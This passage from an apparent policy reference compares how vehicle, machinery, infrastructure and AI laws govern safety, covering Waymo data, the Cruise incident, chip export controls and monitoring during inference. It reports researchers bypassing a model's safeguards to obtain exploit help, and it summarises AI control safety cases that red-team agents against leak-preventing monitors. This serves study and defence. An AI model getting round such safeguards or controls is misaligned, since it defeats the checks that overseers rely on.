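Important matters still unsettled include remote assistance, thresholds for system updates and the practical side of monitoring vehicles in use, according to a list of future work summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Remote assistance matters because people in control rooms help driverless taxis that get stuck. If one of them wrongly tells a car that the road is clear, the cause of any resulting crash lies outside the vehicle that the authority approved.

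The regulation is not yet in force. The treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July still describes it as a draft and gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will enter into force at the end of that period, in late January 2027. Other sources gave different estimates. After the June vote, UN News expected the regulation to take effect in "roughly one month" (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*). CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, expected implementation in late 2026 or early 2027 (*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework*, 2026).

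The EU must then publish it in its Official Journal to complete the process, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026). For now, fully automated vehicles in the EU come under rules from 2022, which also require the manufacturer to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk. At first, those rules allowed approval only in small series, which for cars means at most 1,500 of a type a year. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) removed this limit for cars that park themselves without a driver.

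### America's approach

The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate vehicles and require a recall if they are defective or break a standard. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, May 2026), from the law firm Covington, noted that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. Some states fill part of the gap, such as California, which requires permits for driverless vehicles.

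American officials helped write a second UN text with almost the same technical content, but it is not binding by itself. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start a process for bringing such a text into national law. A country that decides it cannot do so notifies the forum in writing and gives its reasons.

NHTSA relies heavily on crash reports instead. Under an order first issued in 2021, named companies must report certain crashes in which automated driving was active at any time from 30 seconds before impact. They have five days to report if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Less serious crashes go into monthly reports. The companies have similar but narrower duties for driver assistance.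 NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists 106 companies under the order and estimates that automated driving will produce about 5,425 reportable crashes a year.

These reports reach the regulator quickly and help it find defects, but they don't show which company is safest, because the order does not collect the number of miles driven. A company with 10 crashes in 1 million miles has five times the crash rate of one with 100 crashes in 50 million miles. The order also applies after a vehicle is on the road, and an American manufacturer does not have to convince any federal official beforehand that its car would have stopped for the pedestrian behind the van.

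### Britain's separate operator

Type approval mostly doesn't cover who runs the vehicle, but Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does. It requires an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, to take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. If the vehicle makes journeys with nobody responsible on board, a licensed operator must oversee them. If someone can take over, that person is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives while the system is on, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

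If a driverless taxi goes through a red light because its software misreads the signal, the authorised entity is responsible. If the taxi breaks down across the entrance to a fire station and nobody in the control room responds, the operator is responsible. The same company may hold both roles, but separating them lets a software developer supply several fleets without also having to maintain the vehicles. Responsibility will be harder to assign when the software requests help and the operator's staff give the wrong answer.

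The Act sets a safety standard close to the UN's, based on careful and competent human drivers. It also makes it an offence for these companies to give the authorities false safety information or withhold required information, with heavier penalties if a death or serious injury follows. Most of this is not yet in force. The government planned to bring in the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

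### Do driverless cars crash less?

The best evidence comes from Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares crashes on driverless trips in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025 with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. It adjusts the human figures for injuries that nobody reports to the police. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. Crashes with serious injuries were 85% less frequent, but there were so few that the true reduction could plausibly be from 39% to 99%.

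Insurance claims show a similar result. Researchers from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo examined liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to cause 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over that distance, while Waymo had 9 and 2. Claims depend less than crash counts on whether the police attended, and they are better evidence of fault because an insurer pays liability claims only when its customer is at least partly responsible.

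Waymo's employees took part in both studies, though much of the underlying crash data is public. The results are strong evidence that this fleet had fewer injury crashes on these streets than human drivers. They cannot be extended to other companies, and they also leave some questions open about Waymo itself:

- Deaths are too rare to compare over this distance. At the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet does better, it would have to drive about 250 million miles without one.
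- The comparison is with ordinary human drivers, not the careful and competent ones in the UN and British standards.
- The software keeps changing. Miles driven by an old version say less about a new one, and Waymo opened motorway trips to the public only after the period studied.

Waymo's later figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, show a reduction of about 90% in crashes with serious injuries, so the pattern held as the fleet grew. But a low crash rate can hide a specific fault that has not yet caused a crash. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles after its cars had repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

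### The Cruise collision

A crash count can also miss what a vehicle does after a collision. On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but struck her, and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

According to Cruise's recall notice, the car moved the second time because its system had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was designed to move out of traffic. The system did not recognise that someone was under the car. Better perception was one remedy. Another was a rule that the car stays still after hitting a person, or after any collision it cannot classify, which would have prevented the dragging. Cruise made a change of this kind in all 950 of its vehicles. Moving out of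 traffic is normally a sensible precaution, but here it caused injury. A safety case for such a car therefore has to cover what the car does after a crash as well as how it avoids one.

Cruise then also failed to disclose the crash fully. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm hired to investigate for Cruise and General Motors, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. In those meetings, staff played or tried to play a video of the crash, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but did not point out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The company later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

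Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the initial collision, which another driver had caused, but left out the part its own software was responsible for. Regulators learned about that part because there was video. Such omissions are a serious problem for any regime that depends on manufacturers' reports, including the UN's.

### Who checks the safety case?

Critics of safety cases object that the manufacturer chooses the claims, writes the argument and supplies most of the evidence. It wants to sell the car, and people who set out to show that something is safe tend to find reasons to think so. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found, for example, that the aircraft's safety case, completed in 2005, had missed the danger. The team that prepared it had assumed that an aircraft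 with a long record of service was safe, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. An independent adviser was involved but did not prevent these failures.

Supporters of the UN regulation can reply that an authority not only reads the document but also audits the management system, examines the evidence and chooses confirmatory tests. Sidley notes that authorities may also require demonstrations or additional testing. Road data then provides a test of the argument that the manufacturer did not design. If a manufacturer claims at most one serious crash in 10 million miles and its cars have ten in the first 20 million, the claim is almost certainly wrong, even if it looked persuasive at approval.

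The reply is convincing only if the checks are independent in practice. Manufacturers also collect the data from the road, so authorities need other sources to compare it with, such as police reports, insurance claims and complaints from the public. Authorities also need staff who can find the weak point in an argument about a machine-learning system. FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, said in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the rules should be seen as a beginning and not as definitive validation of the technology.

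Mutual recognition makes the quality of each authority more important. During the negotiations, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for authorities would also apply to those that receive an approval from abroad. Britain's representative said they would apply only to the authority granting it, GlobalAutoRegs reports. A manufacturer can therefore look for the least demanding authority, and one weak review could put a car on the roads of many countries. Within the EU, the Commission normally assesses each approval authority every five years and can test vehicles itself, using a different laboratory from the one that did the original tests. Countries outside the EU that accept the same approval have no such inspector.

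## Is infrastructure a source of harm or a place to control it?

Vehicle approval covers infrastructure only where an attack through a server could reach the car. The wider case for regulating the data centres, chips and networks behind AI rests on two claims. One is that harm begins in infrastructure, for instance when a cloud service fails. The other is that infrastructure is a convenient place to stop harm that begins elsewhere, because relatively few companies own it. These claims call for different rules, because an operator can keep a data centre secure and reliable without knowing what its customers compute, but must know something about the customer or the work to stop a harmful use.

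### Outages, stolen weights and dependence

In late 2025, two infrastructure failures that did not begin with a language model disrupted AI services. On 20 October, two automated processes at Amazon's cloud business interfered with each other and left an empty address record for a database service in Virginia. Many companies that relied on it, including the AI search company Perplexity, lost service for hours. A month later, an oversized file crashed software at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, and many people could not reach ChatGPT.

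How much harm an outage causes depends on the system that relies on the infrastructure. A forklift that runs its detector on board keeps working when a cloud service fails. If it sent its camera images to a distant server instead, it would have to stop whenever the connection dropped, and machinery law would hold its manufacturer responsible for making sure it stopped.

Relying on a few suppliers makes outages rarer but wider. Suppose ten hospitals each run a diagnostic model on their own server, and each server is down for nine hours a year. If they all move to a cloud service that is down for three hours a year, their combined downtime falls from 90 hours to 30. But all ten now lose the model at once, so none can take another's patients. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received about three-fifths of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025, according to the market research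 firm Synergy Research Group.

There is less evidence on stolen weights. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, but the best-known leaks did not involve a break-in at a data centre. Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024, an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a model that Mistral had shared early. Theft still matters because the developer loses control of the weights, just as if it had published them.

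### Three EU laws on security and reliability

EU law already regulates these risks, mostly through laws that don't mention AI models.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Cloud companies, data-centre operators and other essential services | Manage security risks, including those from suppliers; plan for disruption; warn authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident |
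| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and hardware that connect to a device or network | Sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities; supply security updates, normally for at least five years; report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Test their systems; keep a register of technology contracts; plan how to replace important suppliers |

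EU member states had to apply NIS2 from October 2024, though many were late. For cloud companies, a complete outage of more than 30 minutes counts as a significant incident. The directive covers data centres that serve other companies, but its recitals exclude those that a company runs only for itself. A developer that trains models in its own data centre may therefore fall outside this part of the law.

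The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties begin in December 2027. It will apply to a forklift with a network connection but not to a car, which has its own cybersecurity rules. It covers installed software and any remote processing that a product needs to function, but generally not a model used only as an online service.

DORA has applied since January 2025 and lets EU authorities supervise critical suppliers directly, much as Britain does. In November 2025 they designated 19 such suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A bank that rents a language model probably has to treat it as a technology service. If the model supports an important function, the bank must plan for losing it. DORA does not require anyone to check whether the model refuses loans unfairly.

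None of the three laws regulates what a model running on the infrastructure does, mainly because they are meant to keep services available and data secure for every customer. A data centre can host a nudification app and still comply fully with NIS2. Companies that rent out processors also usually have no access to their customers' prompts or results. The Digital Services Act forbids member states and the EU from imposing a general duty on hosting companies to monitor what they store or to look for illegal activity. The AI Act comes closer, because Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to secure the physical infrastructure as well as the model, but this duty too is meant to protect the model from others.

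### From selling chips to renting them

The United States uses infrastructure to limit what people elsewhere can do with AI. Since October 2022, it has restricted exports of advanced chips to China so that Chinese companies have less computing power for training and running models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs these controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased them in January by moving some exports to China to case-by-case review. In May, BIS told exporters that chips for companies headquartered in China still needed a licence, wherever the companies would use them.

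Chinese companies could also rent computing power from chips they were not allowed to buy. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from the think tank IAPS, explains that export controls restricted sales of the chips but did not clearly cover their use through the cloud. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January to give BIS authority over remote access. By mid-November, with the bill still pending, Chinese AI companies were hurrying to secure Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026).

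BIS then acted without the new law, issuing a rule on 19 November 2026 that regulates the chips instead of the rental service. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The rule also deleted the export category for model weights, which the Trump administration had stopped enforcing in May 2025.

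"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them. If they run at 40% of their top speed, they perform

760 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 operations per second

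and would need almost 13 months to reach the 10^25 operations at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. In principle, the same chips could fine-tune an 8-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens in under two seconds. The limit is therefore a real obstacle to training a very large model and no obstacle to modifying one.

The rule also adds together the chips in data centres that work as one system, but not those in unconnected ones. That makes sense for training, where chips normally have to exchange results constantly. It makes less sense for running a finished model, because separate data centres can each hold a copy and answer different users.

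### Checks on cloud customers

Export controls depend on where a customer is based. Another approach would have cloud companies find out who their customers are and roughly what they are doing, as banks must under anti-money-laundering rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) sets out the best-known version of this proposal. Cloud companies would secure the models and data they host, keep records of who uses how much computing power, verify what customers report to the authorities, and enforce the rules by refusing or ending service.

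Cloud companies already have much of the information needed to detect large training runs, because they use it for billing. The number of chips a customer rents, multiplied by their speed and the hours of use, gives an upper limit on the size of a training run. Patterns of network traffic and power use can help distinguish a long training run from a service that answers many users. A cloud company could collect all this without reading the customer's data. It would learn that the customer was training a large model, but not whether the model was dangerous.

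A customer could hide a large job by splitting it between several cloud companies, unless a government collected and combined their records. The largest cloud companies also develop models, so their checks on their own research divisions are not independent. American legislators have so far proposed a much milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), but companies that don't look for misuse would have nothing to report.

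### Control while a model is running

Most proposals of this kind concern training, but people can do harm with a model only when they run it, a stage known as inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models during inference and rates how ready each one is, based mainly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen already exist in some commercial form, two could be ready within about three years, two need longer research and one is speculative.

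Ansari then judged each method against 12 kinds of adversary. These combine three levels of capability with four roles: the model's developer, the company that runs it, someone who fine-tunes it or builds software around it, and the user. The table shows some of the results and omits adversaries to whom a method does not apply.

| Method | Readiness | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
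| Counting the tokens in each request | In use | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Identifying customers and logging requests | In use | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Limiting how many requests a customer can make | In use | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Filtering outputs | In use | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Suspending a customer or withdrawing a model | In use | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Hardware proof of which model ran | 2–3 years | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Mathematical proof of which model ran | 5–10 years | 0 | 0 | 3 |

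The paper gives 119 such ratings across the 15 methods already in use. Only 36 are "adequate", 52 are "partial" and 31 are "inadequate". The methods work best when the company running the model cooperates and the user is not very skilled. None is adequate against a company that has a state's resources and runs the model itself, because such a company can falsify its own records. Checks that run on the provider's servers may work better than safeguards inside the model against someone who fine-tunes it.

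A method also counts as "in use" if a major company sells a product with the necessary technology, even if a regulator couldn't rely on the results. For example, providers can record the region to which they sent a request, but those records don't prove which chips processed it. The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed with five, and gave more cautious ratings to two methods that Ansari counts as in use.

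The available controls also depend on who runs the model. A company that sells access to a model can count tokens, filter outputs and suspend users, while one that only rents out chips can do little more than identify the customer, measure the computing power used and cut off service. Closer monitoring would reveal more misuse, but Ansari notes that it would intrude more on privacy, because people ask these models medical and legal questions. Requests also far outnumber training runs, and software generates many of them, so checks designed for a few large customers would not transfer easily.

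### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it could withdraw a model that runs on servers the developer controls. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected cybersecurity partners.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered the company's own foreign employees, and that the order also created uncertainty for cloud companies. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended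 both models for everyone.

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, claimed that the method made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also reports that government researchers tested its safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

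On 26 June, the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* called export controls a "blunt tool" for the purpose. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored access the next day with a new filter. It says the filter blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

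The order's legality is doubtful. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might control: the weights, dangerous outputs and any use of the running model. Weights fit export law best, but ordinary users never receive them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. It adds that the department justified an order covering nearly all foreigners by citing a provision on military intelligence in particular countries. The government could argue that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The essay replies that people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software, yet giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program doesn't count as an export under the rules.

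Lawful or not, the order took effect quickly because Anthropic still controlled the servers' software and the accounts. It was crude partly because Anthropic lacked the kind of customer records that Heim and colleagues proposed. With verified identities, the company could have kept serving Americans, but it would have had to collect identity documents from millions of people. The order also wasn't based on a published standard, a weakness it shared with the payment company's pressure on Civitai. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the episode turned a nominally voluntary testing scheme into a de facto licensing system.

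### Cheaper training and open weights

Such an order could not have recalled a model whose weights were already public. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the demonstration in Anthropic's tests, comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company that generally publishes its models' weights. Britain's cybersecurity agency had also found attackers using cheap open models. Ansari cites an argument that capable open models make control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete, and accepts that rules aimed only at those companies would not govern open models.

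The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability also falls by roughly a factor of three each year, according to Ansari, and the cost of running a model at that level falls even faster. The table applies the threefold rate to a customer with 760 H100 chips, at the American limit, who wants to match a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today.

| When training starts | Operations needed | Training time |
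|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^25 | about 385 days |
| In one year | 3.3 × 10^24 | about 128 days |
| In two years | 1.1 × 10^24 | about 43 days |
| In three years | 3.7 × 10^23 | about 14 days |

If the limit stays the same, after three years it hardly delays the development of a model of today's standard. Regulators could lower it, but each reduction would subject more ordinary customers to it. The most advanced models will have improved by then, so control over chips can still slow a rival's progress at the frontier, but it can't keep a particular ability scarce for long.

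In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned early on that rules built around huge training runs would weaken if developers found other ways to improve models. Such runs had been useful to regulators because they needed scarce chips and energy, so the companies behind them were few and easy to identify. But one alternative Caputo describes, letting models compute for longer when people use them, also needs chips.

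The best reply to the objection is that large-scale use still requires a data centre. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. A person who uses 50,000 tokens a day therefore needs 10^16 operations a day, or about 33 seconds on an H100 running at 30% of its top speed. Ten million such users would need nearly 3,900 chips running day and night. Chinese companies' rush for foreign computing power suggests that a shortage of it still constrains them, even though they can download many models for free.

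Infrastructure controls therefore work better on a mass-market service, or a campaign that runs thousands of agents at once, than on a single person with a graphics card. Someone who makes fake nude images at home needs too little computing power for any cloud company to notice. Checks on cloud customers also would not protect the colleague behind the boxes, because the forklift's detector runs on a chip inside the truck.

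## How would the three regimes treat the same AI component?

Suppose a supplier sells three customers the same machine-learning camera system for detecting people, with identical weights. A truck maker builds it into a driverless warehouse truck, a carmaker into a driverless car, and a safety company into a stand-alone system that closes a road tunnel when someone is walking on the carriageway.

The tunnel system is high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act, which covers safety components in road traffic, energy and water supply, and critical digital infrastructure. Under the narrower definition of a safety component that the European Union adopted in July 2026, the same camera would not qualify if the tunnel operator used it only to count cars.

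All three products in this comparison are new in early 2028, when the Machinery Regulation, the UN rules for automated driving and the AI Act's rules for Annex III systems should all apply.

### Five questions

| Question | Warehouse truck | Driverless car | Tunnel system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is answerable? | Truck maker (Machinery Regulation, Art. 10) | Carmaker (Regulation 2018/858, Art. 13) | Safety company as provider (AI Act, Art. 16); tunnel operator as deployer (Art. 26) |
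| What must they show before use? | The whole truck is safe (Annex III); sometimes a notified body checks the detector (Art. 25) | A safety case and a sound management system (UN Regulation 185), which an authority reviews | Compliance with Arts. 9–15, which the provider assesses itself (Art. 43) |
| What happens after an update? | New assessment if the change is unplanned and substantial (Arts. 3 and 18) | Carmaker assesses every update and asks the authority if it affects the approval (UN Regulation 156) | New assessment if the change is substantial (Art. 43) |
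| What must they record and report? | Safety decisions, for a year (Annex III, 1.2.1); dangerous breaches of the rules (Art. 10) | Data on automated driving and significant safety events (UN Regulation 185) | Logs, for at least six months (Arts. 19 and 26); serious incidents (Art. 73) |
| Who can order a withdrawal? | National authority (Arts. 43 and 45) | National authority (Art. 52) or the Commission (Art. 53) | National authority (Arts. 79 and 82) |

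The supplier's duties depend on the customer. If it sells the detector separately as a safety component for machines, it counts as a manufacturer and must assess the detector itself. For the car, it normally has no direct regulatory duty, only contractual duties to the carmaker. For the tunnel, it must agree in writing with the safety company on the information and technical access the company needs.

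If the supplier trained the detector on too few examples of partly hidden people, the safety company could breach the AI Act's rules on training data. The carmaker would not break any equivalent rule, and neither would the truck maker unless the Commission had already added AI requirements to machinery law.

### Who checks the detector?

The tunnel system is the only one of the three that must meet the AI Act's full high-risk requirements, yet no outside body has to check it before use. Its provider assesses compliance itself and registers the system with a national authority. The tunnel operator also does not have to assess effects on fundamental rights, because Article 27 excludes critical infrastructure.

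The car always needs a public authority's approval. The truck's requirements fall in between. A notified body must examine the detector if fixed weights count as "self-evolving". If they do not, a supplier that sells the detector separately can avoid that examination only by fully applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, according to draft minutes of the Commission's Machinery Expert Group (2026).

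Most existing standards were not written for learned detectors. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) lists several that use test pieces, physical stand-ins for a person. ISO 16001, a standard for earth-moving machinery, includes test pieces for cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors. A test piece works well for a sensor that reacts to any object, but it is weaker evidence about a learned detector, which might recognise the test piece every time and still miss someone crouching behind a box.

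A safety case can cover such situations, but the carmaker chooses much of the evidence. Some countries want more detail. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told the UN forum that the country's national rules were based on the parallel UN text and included additional, more detailed provisions.

### One update, three results

Now suppose the supplier fine-tunes the detector on new footage and offers the new version to all three customers. In this invented example, it misses 0.5% of people in full view, down from 1%, but 15% of half-hidden people, up from 10%. Whether it misses more or fewer people overall in each place depends on the share who are half hidden there.

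| Setting | People who are half hidden | Missed before the update | Missed after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 2% | 1.18% | 0.79% |
| City street | 10% | 1.90% | 1.95% |
| Warehouse | 30% | 3.70% | 4.85% |

The update reduces misses only where fewer than about 9% of people are half hidden, so the supplier's tests cannot show whether it is an improvement for a particular customer.

The carmaker has to assess the update before releasing it and would notice the slight decline if its tests resembled city streets. The safety company would probably welcome the update. It would then have to decide whether the change was foreseen in the original assessment and, if not, whether it affects compliance.

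The update causes the most damage in the warehouse, where the truck maker may be able to approve the update on its own if it planned yearly updates from the start. The maker must still correct the trucks if it has reason to believe they no longer meet the safety requirements.

The Machinery Regulation excludes spare safety components that the original maker supplies to replace identical ones. A new camera with the retrained weights would look identical to the old one but behave differently, so the exclusion arguably should not apply.

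### After an accident

If a car hits a pedestrian in the tunnel because the detector missed her, the safety company must report the incident within 15 days, or within 10 if she dies. The limit is two days if an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The company must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause.

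If a similar accident happened in the warehouse in early 2028, the truck maker would have to report it only if it pointed to a dangerous breach of the rules. The employer must report workplace accidents under national law, but that report may cover who was hurt and not why the detector failed. The Commission's new machinery requirements should close this gap, because they must reflect the AI Act's rules on serious incidents.

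National authorities can order the withdrawal of any of the three products. The European Union's Machinery Regulation lets them act even against a machine that meets every requirement but is still dangerous, and the AI Act has a similar rule. The Commission's role varies more. For machinery it settles disputes between member states, while for cars it can itself order measures across the EU.

No single authority can withdraw the detector from all three settings. Under machinery law, a supplier must keep records for 10 years of which businesses it sold a safety component to, and an authority can ask for them. But these records only need to cover products under the Machinery Regulation, so they may not list the carmaker or the tunnel company. A fault found in a warehouse could remain in cars and tunnels unless the supplier warned its other customers.

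### The same detector, layer by layer

The scores below are this reference's own reading, using the 0-to-3 scale from Darapaneni and colleagues, who did not apply it to machinery or vehicle law. A score of 1 means an indirect rule, 2 a general duty and 3 a specific duty. Each cell gives the reason for the score and the provision.

| Layer | Warehouse truck | Driverless car | Tunnel system |
|---|---|---|---|
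| Infrastructure | **1.** A lost connection must not cause danger; no duty on the server (Annex III, 1.2.6) | **2.** General duty to manage attacks through servers (UN Regulation 155) | **1.** The system must resist attacks; servers covered only indirectly (Art. 15) |
| Weights | **2.** General duty to protect safety-critical data (Annex III, 1.1.9) | **2.** General duty to protect software and data (UN Regulation 155) | **3.** Specific rules on training and test data (Art. 10) |
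| Modification | **2.** General test for any change (Arts. 3 and 18) | **3.** Specific rules for software updates (UN Regulation 156) | **2.** General test for any change (Arts. 3 and 43) |
| System | **3.** Specific rules for control systems (Annex III, 1.2.1) | **3.** Specific rules for automated driving systems (UN Regulation 185) | **3.** Specific rules on logs and oversight (Arts. 12 and 14) |
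| Output | **1.** Detections matter only through the truck's movements (Annex III, 1.2.1) | **1.** Detections matter only through the car's driving (UN Regulation 185) | **2.** General duty to achieve and declare suitable accuracy (Art. 15) |
| Actuation | **3.** Specific rules on braking and detecting people (Annex III, 3.3.3) | **3.** Specific rules on how the car drives (UN Regulation 185) | **1.** People must be able to stop the system; no rule on barriers or signals (Art. 14) |

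The totals are close, at 12, 14 and 12, but the AI Act is strongest on weights and weakest on actuation, where both product regimes score 3. Its low actuation score overstates the gap in practice, because other laws apply to tunnels. For example, a 2004 EU directive requires every tunnel longer than 1,000 metres on the trans-European road network to have traffic signals that can close it.

### Could general-purpose AI follow the same model?

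Machinery and vehicle law hold one company responsible for a finished product, and this approach could work for some general-purpose AI. A company that runs a chatbot on its own model controls the weights, the system and the outputs, so it could be responsible for the whole product, as a carmaker is. The approach fits less well for an agent that uses several companies' tools because, as with the hospital's recruitment agent, the company that assessed the agent may never have tested it with those tools.

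Safety controls that don't depend on the model are another idea worth borrowing. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a monitor that can run on a cheap microcontroller, separately from a car's neural networks. It uses the main software's planned path and raw readings from one lidar to check for objects in the space the car is about to enter. It brakes if an object stays there for a set number of scans, or immediately if the object is close and blocks enough of the path. The monitor does not have to recognise a pedestrian, so it can catch some of the main system's mistakes.

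A spending limit on an agent's bank account works in much the same way, because both controls depend on a boundary that simple software can check. Nobody has an equally simple test for whether a paragraph of medical advice is dangerous.

The controls also need a safe state to fall back on. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a light curtain and safety controller that signal a humanoid robot to stop when someone approaches. This external equipment met performance level e, the highest, and could detect at least 99% of its own dangerous failures. The robot's response to the stop signal had no performance level, because the researchers could not establish how often it would fail dangerously. Software can also be hard to stop safely. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database may leave both copies incomplete.

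For updates, Darapaneni and colleagues point to American medical device rules. Since December 2024, the Food and Drug Administration has let manufacturers specify in advance how they will retrain a model and validate each new version. This approach would suit the person detector, since the truck maker could promise to reject any version that misses more half-hidden people than the one it replaces. The approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the developer would have to choose tests for uses it may not know about.

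Data from use could be an advantage for general-purpose AI. A driverless fleet needs years to show that fatal crashes are rare, while a popular chatbot may have 100 million conversations in a day. But bad advice is often easier to miss than a crash. If the company detects only 1% of harmful answers and finds none that day, there could still have been up to about 300, at 95% confidence.

### Defining the harm instead of the use

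Product safety assumes that the manufacturer can describe where and how people will use the product. The detector's update had different effects in just three places, but a general-purpose model has far more uses. Researchers who want to apply safety cases to advanced AI often avoid having to list every use by choosing a specific harm and asking whether the model could cause it.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer might make for a model's safety: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls prevent it from causing one, it is capable of causing one but trustworthy enough not to, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models improve. For example, a developer whose model can find and exploit software flaws cannot argue that the model is unable to help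 with cyberattacks.

*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) works through the second argument for a hypothetical AI company that wants to use an agent internally without letting it leak sensitive data. A test team tries to make the agent leak data despite the controls. The company then has to argue that the team tried hard enough, that the controls will work as well in real use as in the test, and that its estimate of the remaining risk is cautious. Like the braking monitor, this approach doesn't require anyone to trust the model, but the testers must be able to find the methods a capable model would find. The safety case covers only one harm in one company.

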